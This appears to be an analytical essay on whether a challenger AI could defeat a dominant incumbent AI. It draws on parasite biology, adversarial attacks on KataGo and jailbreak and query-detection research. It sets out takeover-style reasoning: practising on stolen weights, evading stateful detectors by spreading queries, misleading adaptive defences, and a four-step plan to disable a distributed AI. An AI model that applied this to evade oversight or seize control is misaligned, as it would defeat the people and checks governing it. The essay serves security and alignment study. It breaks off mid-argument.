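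The fixed strain was the ancestor of the evolving bacteria. It could kill worms from the first day, but it didn't wipe out any population, even among the worms that could only self-fertilise. Populations died out only when the bacteria kept improving and the worms couldn't. A challenger with a single good exploit is more like the fixed strain.

Among the ordinary worms, outcrossing, which served as a defence, rose from 20% to more than 70% over the first eight generations in the populations with either kind of bacteria. It stayed high against the evolving bacteria, but against the fixed strain it fell back to the level of worms that had never met the bacteria. The defence was a burden to maintain, and it faded when the threat did not change. An incumbent might also drop burdensome defences after a quiet period, which would give a patient challenger a better chance.

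The experiment favoured the parasite, because the researchers selected the bacteria for killing quickly. Other experiments have turned out differently. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) tested the same worm with a different bacterium, and males became less common because they were more vulnerable to it. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes that, in theory, only very harmful parasites keep outcrossing common.

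A host may also have several parasites at once. *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen* (Auld, Hall and Duffy, 2012) examines a North American water flea that suffers from both *Pasteuria* and a more common yeast. The water fleas that resisted the yeast were not especially likely to resist *Pasteuria*. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on rings for a year, and the gift attack still worked.

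### Why uniform hosts fare worse

A parasite that can infect one member of a genetically uniform population can probably infect the rest. Epidemics in fields of nearly identical plants are familiar examples. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, combined 23 studies of hosts other than crops and found moderately less parasitism in the more diverse populations. They call diversity a robust defence overall, but its effect depended on the type of parasite and differed in size between the laboratory and the field.

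Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, analysed 2,004 results from 102 studies, including studies of crops. They also found that genetic diversity protects hosts, though the amount of protection varied widely between settings.

Researchers disagree about which parasites diversity protects hosts against. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) reanalysed 211 comparisons from these two projects, leaving out plants. The protection seemed to apply only to parasites that infect a single host species, whereas Ekroth and colleagues had found it regardless of how many species a parasite could infect. Paplauskas used the number of host species as a rough sign of how closely a parasite must match its host's genes, and acknowledges that this makes the conclusion less certain.

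If Paplauskas is right, variety among an incumbent's components would help against an exploit that works on only one design but do little against one that works on many. The ring attack was closer to the second kind, since it beat several Go programs from different developers. An incumbent made of identical copies would lack the protection of variety even against the first kind.

### Parasites made of computer code

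Parasites can also appear among computer programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and the copies contained occasional random errors. When the memory was nearly full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many mistakes.

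Ray had not designed any parasites, but they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single error could produce one kind. Each program measured its own length by finding a marker at its end. If an error turned a marker in the middle into the end marker, the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The short copy lacked the instructions for copying, but it could reproduce by running those of a nearby program.

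Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites and dominated the memory for long periods. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions got past their resistance. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against one of the resistant programs, and none could invade.

Later, programs appeared that Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying instructions, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor time and used it to make more hyper-parasites. The parasites died out. An exploit that relies on the incumbent's own machinery might similarly give the incumbent a way to counterattack.

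Ray made parasitism possible by letting programs read and run, but not overwrite, each other's code. An incumbent AI could refuse that access. The first parasite was also more than half as long as its host, so Tierra is better evidence that exploits can arise by accident than that a very simple program can exploit a very complex one.

Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray put host programs of 20 different lengths together and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the test with a parasite present, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

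In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used artificial parasites to help evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. The best known network had 60 steps. Without parasites, he evolved 65,536 networks at a time for up to 5,000 generations, testing them on random lists, and the best result had 65 steps. The population usually settled on a few good designs and stopped improving. Most of the tests also became so easy that they no longer separated the better networks from the worse ones.

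Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for each list its network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, the lists that exposed it became more common. The best network now had 61 steps, and the population kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations.

These parasites improved the networks they attacked, much as exploiters improved AlphaStar's main agents, though Hillis called his results preliminary. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests that weakening the parasites can help in evolving sorting networks. The paper addresses disengagement, in which one side wins so completely that the other gets no guidance on how to improve. KataGo's attacker would have had this problem if it had started against the full-strength program.

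### Why few parasites destroy their hosts

Most parasites need their hosts alive, at least for a while. Frozen Evolution says that selection therefore tends to reduce their harmfulness to some optimal level. In Tierra, when hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host to use its copying instructions, so they died and the hosts recovered. A challenger trying to overthrow an incumbent would not need to limit the harm it does. The mildness of most parasites is therefore weak evidence that a challenger would fail, and their success at living off hosts is weak evidence that it could win.

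The bacterium from the Belgian pond does gain by killing its host. According to *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring*, *Pasteuria* sterilises an infected water flea and always kills it, since the spores come out only when the body decays. Decaestecker and colleagues found that bacteria from later years produced more spores and left their hosts with fewer offspring, although they were no better at infecting water fleas. The water flea population still survived. An incumbent that ran as a single system would be more like one water flea, while one made of many separate systems would be more like the population.

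Parasites have sometimes done far more damage to hosts with no previous exposure to them than to their usual hosts. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis, to control its wild rabbits. The virus came from South American rabbits, which it barely harms, but it killed nearly all the Australian rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and Australia still has many of them.

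A chytrid fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has done more lasting damage, probably driving dozens of species to extinction. It can infect hundreds of species, and some carry it without becoming very ill, so the fungus can survive after wiping out one host species.

These two cases are probably the best biological evidence that a challenger could win. Both parasites had adapted to other hosts and then did enormous damage to new ones that had evolved no specific defence. A challenger might likewise develop an exploit on other systems and use it on an incumbent that had never faced anything similar. But even the myxoma virus, which at first killed almost every rabbit it infected, left enough survivors for the population to recover.

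### Many attempts, and hosts that learn

Parasites find new ways to infect hosts by trial and error on a huge scale. If one in a million bacteria happened to have a change that let it infect a resistant host, a population of ten million would contain about ten such bacteria. The failure of all the others would do the species little harm. But a lone challenger with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly fail, and the incumbent might then destroy it. The challenger could probably improve its chances by studying the incumbent instead of trying things at random, but parasites provide no evidence about how much this would help.

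Some hosts can also adapt within their own lifetimes. A person's immune system usually learns to recognise a new infection within days or weeks and may remember it for decades, so few people catch measles twice. Flu viruses survive by changing their surface, which makes them harder to recognise. HIV also changes quickly, and it damages the immune system itself. Similarly, a challenger facing an incumbent that learns from attacks might need to find new exploits faster than the incumbent can respond, or disable whatever detects and repairs the incumbent's flaws.

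## What the attackers were allowed: fixed targets, free queries and repeated attempts

Few people catch measles twice, but KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games to the same ring attack. It learned nothing between games, and the attacker had already practised on a copy of it for as long as the researchers liked. Attackers in the other cases had fewer of these advantages:

| Case | Did the target change during the attack? | Could the attacker run a copy? | Attempts | Cost of a failed attempt | Did one win settle the matter? |
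|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on KataGo | No | Yes | Unlimited | Some computation | Yes, it ended the game |
| AlphaStar's exploiters | Yes, it kept training | In effect, since DeepMind ran both sides | Billions of training steps | Some computation | No, the main agents could learn from the loss |
| The public against OpenAI Five | No | No | 7,257 games | Usually less than an hour | Yes, it ended the game |
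| Professionals against Libratus | Yes, overnight | No | 120,000 hands | Chips and prize money | No, a hand was a tiny part of the match |
| Criminal hackers | Sometimes, once staff noticed | Not usually | Hundreds, against many targets | Usually little, though several went to prison | No, the companies survived |
| AI agents at Hugging Face | Yes, once staff cut off access | Not as far as anyone has reported | Two and a half days of activity | Little | No, the company survived |
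| Parasites | Yes, over generations | No | Millions or more | The death of one parasite | Rarely, since most host species survive |

The attacker that beat KataGo had every condition in its favour and was also among the weakest, playing at about the level of a beginner. Most of the people who succeeded without a copy of their target were highly skilled. Parasites had neither a copy nor any skill, but they had an enormous number of attempts. The cases differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

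### A target that stays the same

A frozen target makes the search easier because what the attacker has learned stays true, so it can build on small gains. The attacker can also use the finished exploit repeatedly. Wang and colleagues point out that frozen targets are common outside their experiment, since developers often train a model once and deploy it without further changes.

The target doesn't have to be completely fixed. AlphaStar's exploiters apparently found useful weaknesses even though the main agents kept learning. An attacker can probably cope with a changing target if it learns faster than the target changes.

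A stronger AI that kept improving itself might change too quickly for attackers to exploit. The writer Gwern argues this in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an essay by the researchers who attacked KataGo. Gwern expects a safe, well-tested AI to stay the same for long periods, which would give attackers time to find a flaw. A self-improving AI would regularly train larger versions of itself that were mostly immune to old exploits. If so, exploits would help bad AIs against good ones more than the other way round.

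KataGo's history partly supports this. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on a very early KataGo network worked poorly on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, and on the latest one. Ordinary training had made that attack obsolete. But an attack on the latest network also worked well on the one from a quarter of the way through, so the ring flaw had survived most of KataGo's training. A self-improving incumbent might outgrow some of its flaws and keep others for a long time.

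### A copy to practise on

An attacker with a copy of the target can lose repeatedly without warning the defender. After Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick, they doubted that their method could beat KataGo again and considered cancelling the training run. A member of the team explains in the comments on the essay that they let it continue because they had idle hardware. A few days later, the attacker began to win. The team could wait because the lost games used only computation.

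Access to KataGo alone had not been enough to reveal the flaw. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it in these ways before. Gwern argues that people checking a system tend to notice the same flaws, while an automated search finds different ones. Fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to a piece of software, often reveals flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades.

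Another commenter thinks people could have found the ring attack by themselves. If 100 good players tested 1,000 ideas between them, and each idea took one player a week, they would finish in ten weeks. Gwern replies that strong open-source Go programs had been available for about six years, and that many players would have liked a way to beat them. Those six years are good evidence that people were unlikely to find the attack by chance, but nobody had organised a search like the one the commenter describes.

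A copy also lets an attacker try many versions of its method and keep the best. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 settings of one attack method on six agents, each with a different defence. Most of the 5% of settings that worked best against one agent were not among the best against the others. An attacker without a copy may therefore have to guess which settings to use.

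### Repeated attempts and the risk of getting caught

Even a poor chance of success becomes a good one if an attacker can try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The public won about 0.6% of its games against OpenAI Five. If each attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of success, 500 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.994^500).

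How much repeated attempts help depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose 0.6% of teams can win every game and the others can never win. A randomly chosen team then has a 0.6% chance of ever winning, whether it plays once or 500 times. The results against OpenAI Five probably lay between this case and full independence, since one team had ten of the public's 42 wins. A challenger gains nothing by repeating a method if the incumbent is immune to it.

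The calculation also assumes that failure is free. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success and a 5% chance that the incumbent catches the challenger, which ends the attack. In the remaining 94.4% of cases nothing happens and the challenger tries again. Sooner or later an attempt either succeeds or gets the challenger caught, and the chance that it succeeds is

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.05) = 0.006 / 0.056 ≈ 11%

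On average, the attack is over after about 18 attempts, so being allowed 500 makes almost no difference. The result depends heavily on how good the incumbent is at catching attackers:

| Chance of getting caught, per attempt | Chance of success within 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |

These rates are only illustrations. The intrusion cases can't supply real ones, because nobody counted all the failed attempts.

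A challenger at risk of getting caught needs better attempts more than additional ones. If practice on a copy raised its chance of success per attempt from 0.6% to 50%, its overall chance would rise from 11% to 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%. A copy is probably most valuable because it lets the challenger make its mistakes where the incumbent can't see them.

Several challengers would also have a better chance than one. If ten each had an 11% chance, at least one would succeed about 68% of the time, assuming they don't all depend on the same flaw and the incumbent learns nothing from catching the early ones.

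### Would a person fall for the same trick twice?

People who discussed KataGo's defeats online disagreed about whether human experts have similar flaws. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that anyone could easily learn a strange strategy that beats a Go professional. Even if one did, Kosoy argued, the professional probably wouldn't fall for it twice. An AI seemed to need many games against an attack to learn to resist it, and an attacker could then find another. Kosoy took this as inconclusive evidence that deep learning lacks something important that people have.

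Others replied that nobody can run an optimiser against a frozen copy of a person. One participant imagined a program that plays a Go professional, then travels back in time to play the same game again, millions of times. It might find a mistaken belief about the game that the professional had never noticed. Others mentioned fraudsters and cult recruiters, who manipulate people into acting against their own interests, sometimes repeatedly.

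One participant answered that people already have strong incentives to find such tricks, yet no stage magician seems able to win at Go just by playing confusing moves. The participant accepted that an attacker might eventually find a trick if it could play a champion many times and erase the champion's memory after each game.

Kosoy's side has the better evidence on how fast people learn. KataGo still lost to variants of the ring attack after training on thousands of examples, whereas Wu thinks people often need only a few. Organisations learn more slowly. Hackers were still deceiving companies' staff by phone and text message years after the method became famous, partly because each new employee can make the mistake for the first time.

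There is much less evidence on whether experts have hidden flaws. The novice's wins over the ring attacker don't settle the question, because nobody had trained the attacker to beat people. We don't know what the right experiment would show, though the other side can fairly say that it is impossible to run. An optimiser might also find only flaws that take great skill to exploit. One participant thought the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's weaknesses would probably be useful only to another top grandmaster.

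Tseng and colleagues avoid the question by using people as the standard. They imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses when a person of ordinary skill should take over from the system. If the person would then consistently and deliberately do much better, the system isn't "human-robust". KataGo fails this test, since even a novice can defend against the ring attack. But a system could pass and still have every flaw that people have, so passing wouldn't make an incumbent safe from a challenger.

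An incumbent AI might learn from attacks as a person does, remembering them and working out why they succeeded, so that a trick might work on it only once. But if the incumbent could be copied, a challenger with a copy could search for exploits by playing it repeatedly and resetting its memory after each game, which nobody can do with a person. The challenger would then need an exploit that wins the first time it is used on the real incumbent.

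### Which of these conditions a challenger could get

The incumbent's weights would be the most useful thing for a challenger to obtain, perhaps through a leak or because the developer had once published them. The challenger could then test attacks in private. But it could also use the copy for everything else the incumbent does well, so it would match the incumbent in skill and be weaker only in hardware, money and allies. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker with a Go program's weights can win half its games against the program without any training, just by using them to choose its moves.

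A stolen copy would also go out of date as the incumbent fixed its flaws. Gwern is pessimistic about obtaining the weights at all, and expects it will be too late by the time anyone has a copy of a dangerous AI.

The two AIs might instead share an ancestor, for example if one company developed both from the same earlier model. The ring flaw survived through most of KataGo's training, so descendants of one model could plausibly keep the same flaw. The challenger could then look for the incumbent's flaws by attacking the ancestor or itself. But the incumbent could do the same, with more computers.

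An exploit would probably work less often if the challenger could practise only on a similar system. The ring attacker, which practised on KataGo, won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero. In the comments on the essay, an experienced Go player says that other Go programs misjudge the finished ring just as badly as KataGo does. The player says the attacker had memorised how KataGo tends to play. It left openings while building the ring that KataGo happened not to use, and made mistakes even in winning positions that KataGo didn't punish. Other programs sometimes chose different moves and escaped, perhaps without detecting the danger.

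Human attackers usually close off their opponent's options once they are winning, which may be why the attack worked better for them on unfamiliar programs. A challenger might therefore do better to work out why an exploit succeeds than to keep training against a substitute. Otherwise, it might have only a 6% chance of success on each attempt, and it may get only one attempt.

Building a good substitute is also difficult. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, discuss attackers who train a substitute to imitate an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. The substitute's training data must closely resemble the original's, and training takes a lot of computation if the original is complicated. An incumbent could make imitation harder by keeping its training data secret.

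### Defences that change as an attacker probes them

Without a copy of the incumbent or a good substitute, the challenger has to test its ideas on the incumbent itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program could therefore defend itself by updating while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. They didn't test this, and most research on such defences concerns image classifiers and language models.

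*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed that a defender store earlier queries and check them for signs that someone is searching for an attack. An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels may need tens of thousands of very similar queries to find a picture that fools it. If each of 20,000 queries had a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker would have an 86% chance of setting off at least one.

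Some attackers get around these defences by spreading their queries over several accounts or adding random changes to make the pictures look less alike. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight, a detector that compares small pieces of each picture with pieces of earlier ones. Their own detector adds secret randomness to this comparison, so attackers can't predict which changes will fool it. It then checks whether each query seems to depend on the previous answers. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but they don't depend on the classifier's answers.

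In tests, the new detector caught essentially all the attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. Other leading detectors caught 97% and had a false alarm rate of 42%. Even 6% may be too high where attackers are rare. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a 6% rate means flagging about 60 innocent users for each attacker. A company might be unwilling to cut them all off, but an incumbent that didn't need their goodwill could.

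Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this kind of trade-off is inherent in the approach. A defender who treats more queries as suspiciously similar catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. They also derive limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch. None of these detectors helps against an attacker who does all the searching on a copy, because the target receives no suspicious queries until the real attack.

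Some defences change a classifier's answers instead of trying to detect attackers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that the best existing defence against attacks that use a classifier's reported probabilities failed when attackers adapted to it. The paper's proposed replacement did better against adaptive attacks, but it was tested only on attacks its own designers had thought of.

The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its developers have forbidden. *Rapid Response* (2024) took a few examples of each new jailbreak, generated many variations and trained a filter on them. The filter greatly reduced the success of similar jailbreaks and some unfamiliar ones, and only slightly increased the number of harmless requests blocked. Like KataGo's repairs, this defence depends on someone noticing the first attacks.

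Later defences try to respond during the attack. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested a defence that keeps learning while an attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and reports that each part of the method helped. *EvoDefense* (2026) uses a second model to write protective instructions, which it revises after each failure. This model learns from attacks during training but is not updated during use, so an attacker might still find a lasting flaw in it.

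Research on defences that adapt to attackers is at an early stage. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing defences as reactive and calls training on a stream of new attacks promising but expensive. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists adaptive defences among the field's open problems. Adapting is difficult partly because a defender may not learn until much later whether an attack worked.

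The survey also warns that an adaptive defence may introduce new vulnerabilities. If an incumbent learned from every query, a challenger could send misleading ones, for example by staging harmless fake attacks until the incumbent stopped reacting to them. That would take many queries, and the incumbent might catch the challenger before the deception worked.

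## What it costs to find an exploit and what it costs to build the target

A challenger has to be able to afford the search for an exploit, whether it practises on a copy or on the incumbent itself. In the Go experiments, we can compare the cost of that search with the cost of the target:

cost ratio = computation spent finding the exploit / computation spent training the target

A ratio of 10% means an attacker needs a tenth of the computation the target's developers used. The Go researchers measured computation in GPU-days. A GPU-day is the work done in a day by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. The original ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, which would cost about $53,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour.

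### What the Go attacks cost

Wang and colleagues calculated that the passing attack took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training, and the ring attack 14%. They estimated that the training took 15,881 GPU-days, which they considered a lower bound. Volunteers did much of the training on their own computers, so the team extrapolated from the known computation for an earlier stage, assuming that each later piece of training data took at least as much computation to generate. Tseng and colleagues allowed for KataGo's deeper search in the later stage and raised the estimate to 21,681 GPU-days, which reduces the ring attack's share to 10%.

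The table uses the later estimates. Each attacker's cost includes the training of any earlier attacker that it started from.

| Attack | Attacker's cost (GPU-days) | Target's cost (GPU-days) | Ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | 20 | 21,681 | 0.1% | 99.9%, no search |
| Original ring | 2,223 | 21,681 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Retrained ring, May 2023 | 3,378 | 25,888 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
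| Gift | 1,865 | 33,482 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,476 | 33,482 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 |
| Larger ring | 3,671 | 41,511 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 |
| Ninth attacker, against the nine-round defender | 7,337 | 28,296 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 |
| New attacker, against the same defender | 1,401 | 28,296 | 5% | 81% at 512 |
| Ring against the transformer | 2,632 | 563 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

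About 6,300 of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went to attackers for it to practise against. The ninth attacker was built on those same attackers, so its total includes those GPU-days too. Removing them from the defender's total alone raises the ratio from 26% to about 33%. Tseng and colleagues also mention an attack that used 8% as much compute as KataGo's defence, which was only part of the network's training.

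The transformer has a ratio above 100% because it took so little compute to train. Its attacker started from the original ring attacker, which had already used about four times as much compute as the transformer. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

An attacker willing to accept a lower win rate could have stopped training earlier. After 750 GPU-days, the original ring attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, with early passing banned. After 1,206 GPU-days, it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised this only to 96%, though they probably helped more against deeper search.

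The attacker made little progress for the first few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. A challenger with less compute might have given up just before the breakthrough. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether more training would have helped the 1,401-day attacker against deep search, so a challenger might not know in advance how much training it needed.

The ratios also leave out failed experiments. Tseng and colleagues report that an attacker that started as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network made no progress in 50 million training steps. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker that lost to ordinary KataGo and found only a flaw created by their own ban on early passing. Someone looking for a first exploit would also have to spend resources on failures like these.

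### What the repairs cost

KataGo's developers used very little compute to train it against known ring attacks. Between December 2022 and December 2023, KataGo's training took about 10,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of its games started from ring positions, and those games took as much compute as the others, this practice took about 31 GPU-days. The attacker that then beat the December 2023 network needed 1,098 GPU-days of further training, about 35 times as much.

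Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the defender used 282, an 18-fold difference. The defender's win rate against the original ring attacker stopped improving after only 14 GPU-days. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack took 1,195, although the team thinks a better choice of practice opponents could have cut the attack by 420 GPU-days.

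KataGo's developers didn't have to pay to find the attack, but an incumbent would probably have to pay for its own search, which could cost far more than the repair.

Repairs might at least mean that the next exploit takes more compute to find. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this when they spent 1,155 GPU-days retraining their attacker, but later results are less encouraging for the defender. Two further attackers started from the retrained one. The first took 1,098 GPU-days to learn to beat the December 2023 network. The second took only 293 GPU-days to learn to beat the May 2024 network, and won more often than the first, even though that network had trained on ring positions for longer.

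Tseng and colleagues suspect that the first of these attackers was slow because of its long series of practice opponents and some bad luck. The 293 GPU-days were 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. A challenger that inherited a good attacker might therefore need much less compute than the totals in the table.

### KataGo's training was a free input

The attackers downloaded KataGo, so they paid only to run it, not to train it. KataGo's developers had also published its earlier versions, which gave the attackers a series of easier opponents.

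Running KataGo's network took about 98% of the computation behind the attacker's own moves. The attacker examined 600 positions a move and used KataGo's network for about half of them, to predict replies. Evaluating a position with KataGo's network takes about 48 times as much computation as with the attacker's small network. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, each of its moves took roughly 13 times as much computation as one of the attacker's.

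This is why the ring attacker played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo but used 10% as much computation. A challenger with a stolen copy of a very large incumbent might not be able to run it often enough to find an exploit.

Without a copy of the target, the challenger could train a substitute. If it had to repeat all of KataGo's training before searching for the ring attack, the training and search together would take 110% of the resources used to train KataGo. The challenger would then have an equally good Go program and would no longer be the weaker side.

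An attacker might be able to develop the exploit against a substitute that takes less compute to train than the target. KataGo was already beating Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training. If an attacker had trained a substitute to that level and then used 2,223 GPU-days to attack it, the total would have been about 13% of the compute used to train the 2022 network, though the exploit would still have to work on the real target.

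Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker trained against one network does not reliably beat another, even a related one. The ninth attacker, trained against the nine-round defender, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% against the nine-round defender. The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used just four visits.

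The challenger could also practise against the incumbent itself. The incumbent would then supply its own computation, which could greatly reduce how much the challenger needs for the search. But the ring attacker needed about a million training games. At one game a minute, these would take almost two years, and the incumbent would have plenty of time to notice.

An exploit takes much less effort to reuse once somebody understands it. The Go expert Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the ring with a fixed inner shape by hand against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The larger ring worked on Pelrine's third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits. If several challengers shared what they learned, only one of them would have to discover the exploit.

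### What it costs to find flaws in software

Flaws in ordinary software can be much cheaper to find. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' AI systems looked for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11 patches for these.

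DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proofs that a flaw exists and patches, among other things, as successful tasks, and puts the teams' total spending at $359,000. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including the patches. The figure is so much higher than $152 probably because several teams found the same flaws and one flaw could count as several tasks.

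Nobody seems to have published what the software cost to write. If each line had cost only $10, the 54 million lines would have cost $540 million, and the search cost less than 0.1% of that. This comparison understates the cost of the search because it excludes the cost of building the systems that carried it out. The prizes for the top three teams alone came to $8.5 million, and the companies that supplied the language models had paid to train them.

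Real flaws may cost more to find than planted ones. After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million for work on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time this work ended in March 2026. If DARPA paid out the full amount, that was about $17,000 per flaw, though the teams also had to work with the software's maintainers. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, still describes finding and repairing flaws at scale as difficult.

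Newer models can find flaws that people and automated tools have missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A better estimate of the price of the search is the total for all 1,000 runs, which was less than $20,000 and also paid for several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, one of them 16 years old.

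As in the Go experiments, the searcher had a free copy of the target. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the source code and let it run the programs with no defender watching. The $20,000 also excludes the cost of training Mythos Preview, so a challenger would need a comparable model before it could search at that price.

An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit. Crashing an OpenBSD machine doesn't give an attacker control of it, and Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit at all. The cost of this second step depends heavily on the attacker's ability. In several hundred attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. Anthropic repeated the test with the newer Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. Unless Mythos Preview cost vastly more to run, its working exploits were much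 cheaper to produce.

### What it costs to repair software

The systems in DARPA's competition took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and some patches were only one line long. Getting real software patched takes much longer. Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before it sends them to the software's maintainers, who then have to fix the flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic said maintainers had patched the flaws it named publicly but had fully patched fewer than 1% of all the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found.

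Users also have to install the patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official from the US health research agency ARPA-H says that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. An attacker who finds a flaw cheaply may therefore be able to use it for months, even if the patch is easy to write.

An incumbent AI could probably patch flaws faster, because it wouldn't have to persuade thousands of hospitals to update their computers. But it would still have to test its patches, since a bad one could disable the systems it was meant to protect.

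Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as automated testing tools have done, but they think attackers might benefit more at first. They work for a company that sells AI models and has a commercial interest in the optimistic forecast. The low cost of writing patches supports their view, but the large number of unpatched flaws suggests that the early period could be dangerous.

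### Whether the ratio would hold for a much larger AI

No one has measured how the ratio of the attacker's training compute to the target's changes as systems grow. KataGo's training compute almost doubled between the 2022 and May 2024 networks, while the ratio for the ring attacks went from 10% to 9%. These figures are only weak evidence of a stable ratio, because the later attacker built on earlier ones and won less often. The transformer took much less compute to train than KataGo and had a far higher ratio, but its attacker had also inherited most of its training.

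Suppose training an incumbent took a million times as much computation as training the 2022 KataGo network, or about 22 billion GPU-days. If finding an exploit still took 10% as much computation as training, the challenger would need 2.2 billion GPU-days. If it took the same amount of computation as the original ring attack, the challenger would need only 2,223. The requirement would probably be well above the lower figure, because a larger incumbent would need more computation to run in practice games, but we can't estimate how far above from the Go results.

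Researchers could start to measure this by training programs of several sizes in the same way, then recording how much computation an attacker needs to reach a fixed win rate against each. Each attacker would have to start from scratch, because the total for one that built on earlier attackers would leave out the computation they had used.

Even a small percentage of the incumbent's training compute could be too much for a challenger with little hardware. Suppose the incumbent trained for 100 days on all its computers, and the challenger has 1% as much computing power. A search that used 10% of the incumbent's training compute would take the challenger 1,000 days, long enough to train ten new versions of the incumbent. If the challenger started with a good attacker and needed only 0.7%, as the larger-ring attack did, it could finish in 70 days.

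## Whether one exploit could defeat an AI with many parts that can repair itself

A Go program that loses a large group can't put the stones back, and the loss usually decides the game. An AI that runs in forty data centres could lose one and rebuild it from copies in the other thirty-nine. To defeat such an AI, an exploit would have to do four things:

1. Reach the incumbent's systems, including any that it keeps disconnected from the rest.
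2. Disable enough of them that the others can't keep the incumbent in power.
3. Keep them disabled until repairs would come too late.
4. Prevent a later recovery from backups, spare hardware or outside help.

The hackers who broke into large companies completed the first step and part of the second, and the companies survived. If rivals were ready to seize the incumbent's data centres, the third step might need to last only a few hours.

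The speed of repair can matter more than the size of the attack. Suppose the challenger disables 20% of the working systems each day, and the incumbent repairs 80% of the broken ones. The share out of action settles where the two flows are equal:

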